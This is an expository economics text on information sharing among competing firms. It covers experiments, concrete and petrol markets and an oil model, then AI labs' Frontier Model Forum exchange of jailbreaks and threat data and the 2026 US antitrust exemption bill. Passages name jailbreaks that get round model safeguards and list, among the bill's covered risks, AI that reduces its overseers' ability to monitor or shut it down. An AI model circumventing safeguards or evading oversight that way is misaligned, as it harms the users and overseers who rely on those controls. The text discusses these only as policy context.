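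In half of the sessions, both firms had the same cost. A manager who learns that this cost is high wants the rival to know, because the rival will then produce less. A manager who learns that it is low prefers to stay silent, so that the rival may think the manager doesn't know the cost. The theory therefore predicts that, when a manager may be uninformed, informed managers will reveal a cost of 4 or 6 and hide a cost of 2.

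Ackert and colleagues' formulas for output and profit also show how much a firm would gain or lose in each round by revealing its cost, if rivals responded as predicted. The table sorts the cases by this gain.

| Chance that the manager knows the cost | Cost | Gain from revealing it | How often managers revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | −14 cents | 16% |
| 90% | 2 | −6 cents | 57% |
| 70% | 4 | 10 cents | 60% |
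| 90% | 4 | 16 cents | 75% |
| 70% | 6 | 27 cents | 92% |
| 90% | 6 | 32 cents | 100% |

The more managers stood to gain from revealing a cost, the more often they revealed it. The only clear departure from the prediction is in the second row, where the mistake cost only 6 cents. The order of the percentages is striking, but their exact values mean little because only eight managers took part at each probability.

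Rivals also reacted, but less than predicted. When the manager revealed a cost of 6, they produced 0.51 units less than when the manager revealed nothing, about half the predicted reduction. When the manager revealed a cost of 2, they produced 0.66 units more.

The theory predicted behaviour poorly when managers always knew the cost. By the unravelling argument, rivals should then infer from silence that the cost is 2, and managers should reveal costs of 4 and 6. Instead, managers revealed a cost of 4 in only 35% of cases and a cost of 6 in only 53%, while they revealed a cost of 2 in 28%. If the three costs came up equally often, the average cost when a manager stayed silent was about 3.7, close to the overall average of 4, so a rival who inferred nothing from silence would have been nearly right on average.

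In the remaining sessions, the manager's cost was unrelated to the rival's, as with the growers' private costs. Managers who might be uninformed should now reveal a cost of 2 or 4, to show that they will produce a lot, and hide a cost of 6. The theory predicts that rivals will respond to a revealed cost of 2 by producing about one unit less. They produced 0.29 units less, which is not a statistically significant difference. Managers revealed a cost of 2 in 47% of cases, a cost of 4 in 52% and a cost of 6 in 42%, and these differences are not significant either. Because rivals hardly responded, managers had little reason to reveal some costs and hide others.

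### News about the market and news about oneself

Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, ran a larger experiment with 210 students in Cologne, most of them studying business or economics. Demand was either low or high, and a firm that learned the level of demand could reveal it or claim not to know it. The theory predicts that firms that set quantities reveal only low demand, so that rivals produce less, and that firms that set prices reveal only high demand, so that rivals charge more.

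The students played 50 rounds of this game after 20 practice rounds in which everyone knew demand. The table covers five of the seven versions. Low and high demand were equally likely, and each firm that could learn demand learned it 90% of the time.

| Firms choose | Products | Who can learn demand | Revealed low demand | Revealed high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Identical | One firm | 97.8% | 46.4% |
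| Quantities | Identical | Both firms | 85.5% | 56.1% |
| Quantities | Less similar | One firm | 81.8% | 13.6% |
| Prices | Less similar | One firm | 38.9% | 94.7% |
| Prices | Less similar | Both firms | 41.9% | 84.5% |

The reversal between quantities and prices is clear, and so is the tendency to reveal too much. In a final round, the students had to choose a rule before seeing any news. Of the 90 quantity-setters in the versions where high and low demand were equally likely, 42 chose to reveal only low demand, as predicted, but 39 chose to reveal everything. Of the 45 price-setters, 28 chose to reveal only high demand and 14 chose to reveal everything. Jansen and Pollak suggest that some students who revealed too much may not have seen the strategic value of silence, some may have felt that silence was a lie, and some may have wanted to avoid guessing what an uninformed rival would do.

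Revealing too much also reduced profit only slightly. With identical products and one informed firm, the model implies that hiding high demand raises the firm's profit by only 1.8%, while hiding low demand lowers it by 21%. The small gain from hiding high demand cannot fully explain why students revealed it, though. When the products were less similar, the gain was even smaller, about 0.9%, yet students hid high demand far more often.

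In the version where both firms could learn demand, firms that concealed high demand from their rivals produced 108.0 units on average, compared with 101.8 when both firms knew that demand was high. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, because a rival that doesn't know demand is high produces less and leaves more of the market to the firm that does.

In another version, low demand was 90% likely, and one firm learned demand only 30% of the time, while its rival learned it 90% of the time. If the poorly informed firm revealed high demand, the rival would usually know about the demand already. It would learn only that the other firm also knew and was about to produce a lot, so it would produce less. In theory, the poorly informed firm should therefore reveal high demand and hide low demand. Students in this role did the opposite, revealing low demand in 93.5% of cases and high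 demand in 36.6%.

The failure resembles the one Ackert and colleagues found with private costs. Raith separated two effects of publishing a signal. Rivals can learn about their own profits, and they can learn about the firm that published it. In both experiments, subjects acted on the first effect and ignored the second. The prediction that quantity-setters reveal their private costs depends entirely on the second effect. It is among the firmest results in the theory but has little support in these experiments.

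Real managers may understand the second effect better than students who played for two hours. Feedback also seems to matter, since Jansen and Pollak cite two earlier experiments in which unravelling did occur once the players who received the information had enough feedback.

### Repeated play in the laboratory

When the same firms compete repeatedly, sharing may also support collusion. In *Information Sharing and Tacit Collusion in Laboratory Duopoly Markets*, Cason and Mason (1999) ran 45 repeated duopolies in which sellers were uncertain about demand. Sellers generally shared their information when they could, probably because they disliked risk, and output fell in some states of demand. Some sellers also seemed to withhold information to punish rivals that would not collude. But output was similar in the control markets, so sharing by itself did not substantially increase collusion.

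What firms talk about seems to matter more. In *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020), subjects who sold in several markets could exchange either verified data about past conduct or non-binding messages about future conduct. The verified data raised prices only slightly, and the messages raised them more. This agrees with Vives's ranking, in which private communication about future plans carries a high risk of collusion. It also suggests these subjects found it harder to agree on how to collude than to detect cheating.

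### Danish concrete

In the best-known field study, by contrast, the exchange of past prices seems to have been enough. In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave individual customers large confidential discounts. The competition authority believed that builders would get better deals if they could see what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants and publish them plant by plant.

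Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, traced what followed. Average prices rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. The rise was sharpest around Aarhus, where prices at four plants jumped by 20–25% between April and July. These plants' prices differed from their average by up to 30% early in the period but by only 2–4% at the end, when the largest discounts had disappeared. The authority had released the January figures on 8 April and the April figures on 5 July, so prices jumped just as the firms first got reliable information about each other's discounts.

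Albaek and colleagues found little sign that a recovery in construction had also raised prices. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41% of their capacity, which implies that they used about 27% in 1994. Wages hardly changed, and cement became cheaper.

Regional differences also suggest that publication caused the price increases. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where most plants had no close rival to watch.

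The study has no comparison group. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from other regions or from before January 1994, so they could not rule out that prices were unusually low when the data began. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996. It had hoped that list prices and actual prices would converge, and they had, but only because actual prices rose.

The firms probably could not have set up this exchange themselves. A firm that gives secret discounts has a strong incentive to misreport them to a trade association, and nobody can check its reports. The authority accidentally solved this problem by collecting real invoices.

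### Why it matters who sees the prices

Publishing prices informs both buyers and sellers, which has opposite effects on prices. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, use a simple model of the buyers' side. Suppose two concrete plants serve the same town, where builders will pay up to $20 a cubic metre above cost. A share φ (phi) of the builders compare both plants' prices, while the rest go to one plant at random and buy there unless it charges more than they will pay. If the plants compete, the model implies that the average mark-up builders pay is 1 − φ times the $20 maximum. When 40% of builders compare prices, the average mark-up is $12. If publication raises that share to 60%, it falls to $8.

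The repeated game from the previous section describes the sellers' incentives. Suppose the plants try to keep the mark-up at $20. A plant that secretly undercuts wins all the builders who compare prices, including the half that would have gone to its rival. Until the rival notices, the plant's monthly profit is higher than under collusion by φ/2 of the two plants' total. After collusion breaks down, its monthly profit is lower than under collusion by the same amount. The gain and the loss are both proportional to φ, so φ drops out of the condition for collusion. As with the two mills, collusion requires δ^L to be at least 1/2, where L is the number of months before the rival discovers a secret discount.

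In this example, informing builders lowers the competitive price and does not affect how easy it is to collude. Informing the plants reduces L. If δ = 0.9 and a discount stays secret for a year, δ^L is 0.28 and collusion fails. The Danish authority sampled prices once a quarter and published them about three months later, so the plants would learn of a discount within about six months. Then δ^L is at least 0.53, and the plants can hold the mark-up at $20. Publication could therefore lower the average mark-up from $12 to $8 or raise it to $20. If the plants exchanged prices only with each other, L would fall but φ would not rise, so buyers would face the risk of collusion without the benefit of easier comparison.

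### Petrol in Chile and Germany

Two studies of petrol prices, both with comparison groups, fit this account. In 2012, Chile required every petrol station to post its prices on a government website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The website covered Santiago from March and added other regions in stages until July. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2018) used data from six cities between 2010 and 2013 to compare stations already on the website with stations in regions not yet covered.

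Stations' margins rose by about 6.5 pesos a litre, or 9%. The estimate stays between 8% and 11% whichever city Luco leaves out, and margins rose at all four major brands. But margins rose by about 12% in the poorest neighbourhoods and fell by about 4% in the richest.

Location data from a price-comparison app suggest why. A station's margin tended to rise with the number of searches made near it up to a certain level, and to fall beyond that. Once Luco took searches into account, income no longer had a significant effect. In Luco's model, quicker detection of price cuts raises the price that colluding stations can sustain, and better-informed drivers lower it. Buyers therefore have more protection in this model than in the concrete example, where the share of informed buyers affected only the competitive price.

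The evidence on searching is weaker than the evidence that margins rose on average. The app cannot distinguish a driver looking for cheap petrol from a station manager checking on rivals, and drivers may search more because they expect prices to be high. The comparison between regions was also short, because every region had joined within five months.

Germany introduced a similar system in September 2013. Petrol stations had to report every price change to a central database, which supplied apps for drivers. Montag and colleagues compared German prices with French ones, using 20.5 million reports from users of an earlier app to establish what German stations had charged before the change. Petrol prices fell by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. The effect weakened after five months and settled between 1% and 2% for both fuels. It grew again where local radio stations began to announce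 the cheapest prices.

German fuel sellers already knew each other's prices, because the big oil companies had required their stations to check local competitors several times a day. The database therefore added little to what they knew, and most of the new information went to drivers. Montag and colleagues see this as the main difference from Denmark and Chile, where they think publishing prices probably stabilised collusion.

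Petrol prices fell more than diesel prices, which supports their explanation. The same stations sell both fuels, but diesel drivers cover about twice the distance in a year, so they already had more reason to compare prices. Suppose an app reaches 10% of all drivers. If 40% of drivers already compared prices, the app informs another 6% of all drivers, but if 60% did, it informs only another 4%. Prices should therefore fall more for the fuel whose buyers were less informed.

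| Market | What publication told sellers | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Rivals' secret discounts | Nothing | Prices up 15–20% in less than a year |
| Chilean petrol | Rivals' prices, almost at once | Regions that joined later | Margins up about 9% |
| German petrol | Little that was new | France | Prices down about 2.7% |
| German diesel | Little that was new | France | Prices down about 1.8% |

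The Chilean figure is a percentage of the station's margin, while the German figures are percentages of the pump price, so their sizes can't be compared.

Studies of other markets also give mixed results. Luco cites research showing that margins on Italian motorways fell by 20% after signs began to show the prices of nearby stations. In Israel, supermarket prices fell some months after stores began publishing them online. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to report their next day's prices to the authorities. The stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate as a cartel, so a study that ended after two or three years would have missed the coordination.

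### Taking the data away from one seller

Ending a price exchange that helps sellers collude should lower prices, but it may not if only one firm loses access. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol sellers that had all received detailed and frequent data on each other's prices. After an antitrust settlement, one firm lost access while the others kept it. Price competition weakened and margins rose.

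Byrne and colleagues attribute this to commitment. A firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot react to them, and the rivals know it. The pizzeria example shows how this can raise prices. With a = 15, b = 0.5 and no costs, each pizzeria charges $10 if they set prices at the same time. If only the second can see its rival's price and respond to it, the first does best to charge $10.71, and the second responds with $10.18. Both pizzerias earn more than before, and their customers pay more.

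A firm can gain here because its rivals know what it can't see, much as a player in the earlier card game lost because the other player knew what they had seen. This gives an authority that wants to end a data exchange a reason to be cautious about removing only some of the participants.

### What private costs are worth in the oil market

*Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information* (Aryal and Zincenko, 2023) estimates the effect in the earlier tables, where firms share what they know about costs or demand and then compete once. None of the field studies above measures this effect. Aryal and Zincenko estimate it for the world market in crude oil, treating 20 oil-producing countries as firms that set quantities each month and know only their own costs.

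In this model, a country's output falls in a straight line as its cost rises. Aryal and Zincenko can therefore use changes in output to infer changes in cost that outsiders cannot observe. They infer cost changes that affect every country from movements in output common to all of them, and they infer demand from prices and total output. Using 336 months of data from 1992 to 2019, they estimate how much costs vary for each group of countries. They then simulate the same market as if every country knew the others' costs.

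In the simulation, average output is 7% higher and the price is 18% lower. Deadweight loss, the surplus lost because output is too low or comes from high-cost producers, is about 16% lower.

Average output rises in the simulation because some countries stop producing when they learn that others have lower costs. When the strawberry growers shared their costs, their average total crop did not change, because their costs were too close for either to stop planting. Suppose instead that each grower's cost is either $10 or $80 a crate, and the price is again 120 − Q dollars. When one grower has the low cost and the other has the high cost, they plant 42.5 and 7.5 crates if they don't share. If they share, the low-cost grower plants 55 crates and the other plants nothing. Averaged over all combinations of costs, sharing raises the total crop from 50 to 52.5 crates and lowers the price by $2.50.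 Consumer surplus still falls slightly, from $1,556 to $1,517, because the crop varies less, so a lower average price is not enough to show that buyers gain.

This feature also makes the estimate hard to accept at face value. In the simulation, countries often produce no oil for a month, which no country in the data ever did. Aryal and Zincenko also acknowledge that their model leaves out coordination within OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and ignores the choice between pumping oil now and keeping it for later. The study assumes that countries compete as the theory says and uses the data to estimate the size of the effect within that model, without testing whether the model is right.

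### What each kind of evidence can test

The experiments test what firms want to reveal and how rivals respond. They cannot show how buyers respond, because a formula replaces the buyers, so any effect on consumer surplus depends on the demand curve the experimenter chose.

The field studies cover real buyers, but the information in them is mostly about prices that firms already charge. They test whether sellers use this information to collude and whether buyers use it to shop around. Directly testing the one-shot models' predictions for buyers would require a market where competing firms started or stopped pooling forecasts or cost data while their ability to watch each other's prices stayed the same.

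## What AI labs share and the dispute over antitrust law

Since March 2025, six large AI developers have had a standing agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attacks on them and dangerous things the models can do. The agreement does not cover demand, costs or prices, the subjects of most of the theory so far. In 2026, a political dispute began over whether US antitrust law should let the companies share more, and whether it should let them agree to slow down.

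### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. All six have signed the agreement, which the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that make a model less safe or secure, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards.
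- Threats: attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including who may be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. Some sharing began before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

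The Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported using the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either honest research or an attack. Some of this is know-how, since a rival can adopt a safety protocol as well as learn from it.

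Almost everything the public knows about this exchange comes from the Forum itself. The update includes no figures for how much each company shared, no example of a safeguard that changed as a result, and no information on whether a company that contributes nothing still receives what the others contribute. In the oligopoly models, that rule can determine whether firms share at all.

Schnabel and Crane point out in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the Forum's members include no startups or smaller companies, and that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has not joined. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

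### Why members had not discussed how to stop distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It has many legitimate uses, but US labs accuse Chinese competitors of using deception to distil their models on an industrial scale. The copy can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards, as Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House of Representatives subcommittee in June (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

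One lab may see only part of a distillation campaign, because the same people can send queries to several labs from many accounts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that labs compare account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and coded versions of prompts. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect these campaigns.

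Meserole's testimony two months later showed how limited this was. Schnabel and Crane quote him as telling the subcommittee that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He added that because of antitrust concerns they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Discussing how to identify a distiller carries different legal risks from discussing how to stop one. Labs identify a distiller by comparing records, but to stop one they might agree to close the same accounts or restrict access to their newest models. A court could treat such an agreement as a boycott or a limit on output.

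### What the law already allows

The main US law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se. A plaintiff then has to prove only that the competitors made the agreement, and the competitors cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining whether the agreement does more to harm competition in its market than to help it.

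Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that exchanging prices does not always harm competition and is not illegal per se. But an exchange can be evidence of a price-fixing agreement, which is illegal per se.

Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because courts applying the rule of reason consider only effects on competition.

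This matters more for a slowdown than for an exchange of safety information. A lab that warns a rival about a jailbreak may not need a safety defence, because the warning does not obviously reduce competition. Labs that agree to delay their models are restricting what they sell, whatever their reason. Similarly, Schnabel and Crane presume that current law permits some sharing of information about AI security risks, but warn that a coordinated delay could be illegal per se.

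Even a small legal risk can deter a lab from sharing. Suppose a lab finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model. Warning the rival would prevent $5 million of harm to the public but bring the lab only $50,000 worth of goodwill. If the lab's lawyers see a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lawsuit that costs $100 million, the expected cost of the warning is $100,000, which is more than the lab would gain, so it stays silent.

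Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In late 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they showed how the agencies would assess a joint project. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

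### The proposed exemption

On 23 July 2026, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the Senate). The bill is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

The bill applies to six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
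- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or benefits one of the four countries.

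Many AI incidents fall outside this list. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions or made biased hiring decisions, its developer would have to rely on existing law, rather than the bill, to share the details with rivals.

The first exemption lets two or more organisations share information or assistance about a covered risk if they do so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the bill protects know-how as well as facts. The definition of "exclusive purpose" allows an insubstantial part of the activity to serve other purposes.

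The second exemption covers agreements to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI. Before the restriction begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that identifies the specific risk and the restriction's scope. The bill doesn't require approval or a waiting period. The department must keep the notice secret from the public, so customers might never learn that a product was late because its maker had agreed with rivals to delay it.

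A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Those limits may be hard to enforce inside an AI lab, because researchers who learn that a rival's model can carry out long cyberattacks also learn something about how advanced that model is, and they still know it when they return to their own work.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so to qualify, a company accused of breaking antitrust law must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the required purpose. Plaintiffs could still sue. In the example of the lab with a one-in-a-thousand risk, the bill would make the lab more likely to win a lawsuit, but the lab would still have to pay to defend itself.

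Even if the companies prove their good faith, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop them by showing that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, a joint delay might give a less careful developer time to catch up.

### What the exemption leaves out

The bill's protection for exchanges does not cover price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or "exchanges of price or cost information". The last exclusion applies to the kind of data that Danish concrete makers received before their prices rose.

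The bill does not define cost. Suppose a lab tells its rivals that a new safeguard blocks 90% of dangerous requests but makes each answer 5% more expensive to produce. The 5% figure would help the rivals decide whether to adopt the safeguard, but it is also cost information.

The exclusion does not mention release dates or product plans, although Vives considers private communication about future plans riskier than sharing cost data. Under the bill, a lab could share a release date only if it could prove a security purpose. That may be possible if, for example, several labs want to fix a flaw they share before any of them releases a new model.

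The ban on boycotts could also limit how labs respond to distillation, which the sponsors named as a main reason for the bill. Labs that agreed to close the accounts of the same suspected distillers might need to treat the agreement as a limit on the use of AI and notify the Justice Department under the second exemption. The list of exclusions applies only to exchanges, not to agreements to delay or limit AI.

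The table shows how current law and the bill would probably treat different kinds of conduct. The classifications are inferences from the legal rules above and the text of the bill.

| What the labs do | Under current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| One warns another about a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon | Rule of reason; probably legal | Exempt |
| They compare the prices they plan to charge | Rule of reason, but possible evidence of price-fixing | Not exempt |
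| One privately tells another when it will release a model | Rule of reason; risky | Exempt only if its purpose is to reduce a covered risk |
| They agree to delay their next models by three months | Possibly illegal per se | Exempt if they notify the Justice Department first and their purpose is to reduce a covered risk |
| One decides alone to delay its next model | Legal | No exemption needed |

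Congress had not passed the bill by mid-September. Its two Senate sponsors, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Senate's record. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, also said the text was in the defence bill, but described the odds of Congress passing any AI proposal before the end of the year as slim.

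### The talks of September 2026 and the lawsuit

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of its most advanced systems. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal, Lehane compared this work to cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

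On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed, mostly through public statements on 12 September, to slow down, and that this reduces the value of the subscriptions. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

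The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down by its own decision. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case therefore depends on proving an agreement. Competitors often act alike because they face the same conditions, and section 1 does not prohibit that. If four chief executives each say that the industry should slow down, they may be accepting a proposal or expressing the same opinion. In his essay, Amodei anticipated this problem and suggested that the government mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them.

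None of this requires the labs to exchange private information, and they can share warnings about jailbreaks without slowing down. But a lasting slowdown would probably require them to exchange private information. Anthropic wrote in an essay quoted by Lawfare that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. To verify this, labs would need to know what their rivals were training, just as members of a cartel need to know whether anyone is undercutting the agreed price. Information exchanged to check compliance with a safety pause could therefore also show labs how fast their rivals were developing new products.

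### A standards body run by the labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a permanent organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that they were exploring a body modelled on the regulator that US brokerage firms run for themselves. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

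Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which is expected to set rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

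According to 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group has not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave this to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The article also reports that some people in the industry worry the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might have little say in its rules.

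The new body could get labs to share more than the Forum does, because it would set rules for reporting incidents, while the Forum's agreement is voluntary. The difference depends on whether the body can punish a lab that reports nothing, and the companies have not announced what powers it will have. Rivals would learn less about one another if only the body's staff could read the reports than if every member could.

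### Exemption, guidance or neither

The September talks changed the debate. Before them, the Forum had asked what its members could tell each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Arguments about sharing information do not always apply to this exemption, and vice versa.

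Schnabel and Crane, who developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, argue for an exemption on the grounds that researchers who find a flaw need to contact their counterparts at other labs quickly, and that company lawyers can't approve this while the law is unclear. They cite a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious lawyers would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival labs. Felstead (2025) also warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing.

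Schnabel and Crane want Congress to act because agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Uncertainty remained, and Congress passed the exemption the following year. Schnabel and Crane accept that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal but argue that it made the law far clearer. The September lawsuit supports their point about private plaintiffs, although it concerns an alleged slowdown rather than an exchange of information.

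They also defend coordinated delays. Three US labs about to release models with similar hacking abilities might each prefer to start with a small group of trusted users. But if one lab releases its model widely, a foreign developer can distil that model, and the other two labs gain little by waiting. Labs might also want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but a lab that does so alone may lose customers to its rivals.

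It is less clear how much the law holds the labs back. The main evidence is what the companies and their employees say, some of it off the record, and the companies would benefit from an exemption. Google has endorsed the bill, while OpenAI's policy chief saw no need for a waiver to work on safety with two rivals. Labs may also have commercial reasons to keep information from each other, as Schnabel and Crane acknowledge, and an exemption would not remove them. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by Senator Adam Schiff's office in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), argues that companies would at least "lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still shared little after the bill passed, that would suggest antitrust law had not been the main obstacle.

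Others want guidance from the agencies rather than legislation from Congress. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. This expert also worried that if safety could justify a loss of competition, companies would soon use other social goals as excuses.

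The Chamber had asked these experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, so their answers are of little help in judging whether labs need protection to exchange warnings. On that question, Meserole asked in his written testimony for clear guidance on what companies may share, but not for an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An article in Lawfare is closer to Schnabel and Crane's position and suggests that Congress either create safe harbours within existing laws or copy the cybersecurity exemption.

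Opponents doubt the companies' motives. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned whether they were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits to development. The administration's term "moat-digging" means building barriers that protect established firms from new competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

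The leading labs could profit from a joint slowdown. If they all released new models less often, each could spend less on development without falling behind the others, and customers would wait longer for improvements. There is less reason to suspect a warning about a jailbreak, which does not by itself delay anyone's product. The bill treats exchanges and delays in separate paragraphs, so Congress could protect exchanges without permitting delays. That would address much of the opposition, but it would not let labs coordinate delays to give the government more time for testing.

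## Sharing safety findings and incident data

The Frontier Model Forum's members share information about risks, such as incident reports, and know-how that lets rivals do something they couldn't do before, such as a method for blocking jailbreaks. The oligopoly models cover only information. Economists have studied know-how separately, mostly in models of industrial research and computer security. They built none of these models for AI labs, so we can only infer what the models imply for labs.

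### Announcing a low cost and giving away the method

Two firms sell identical products, and each chooses how much to produce. The gap between the most any buyer would pay and a firm's unit cost is 12 for both firms. One firm then discovers a technique that lowers its unit cost by 3, which widens its gap to 15. When both firms know both gaps, each produces (2 × its own gap − its rival's gap) / 3, and its profit is its output squared.

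| What the rival receives | Innovator's output | Rival's output | Innovator's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it is unaware of the discovery | 5.5 | 4 | 30.25 | 10 |
| News that the innovator's cost has fallen | 6 | 3 | 36 | 9 |
| The technique itself | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

In the oligopoly models, a firm with good news about its cost moves from the first row to the second by sharing that news. If the innovator also shares the technique, its profit falls from 36 to 25, while its rival's rises from 9 to 25. Total output rises from 9 to 10, consumer surplus from 40.5 to 50, and total surplus from 85.5 to 100.

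The firms' joint profit also rises, from 45 to 50, so the rival could pay any amount between 11 and 16 for the technique and leave both firms better off. But if the technique cut costs by more than 8, sharing it would lower joint profit, and no payment could make both firms agree to it.

The innovator might still give the technique away if it also prevented accidents. An accident at one firm can hurt both, for example by frightening customers or prompting new regulation. The innovator gains by sharing if this lowers its own expected accident losses by more than 11. If it would lose 200 in an accident, sharing has to reduce the probability of one by more than 5.5 percentage points. Otherwise it keeps the technique to itself, although sharing would raise total surplus by 14.5 even if it prevented no accidents.

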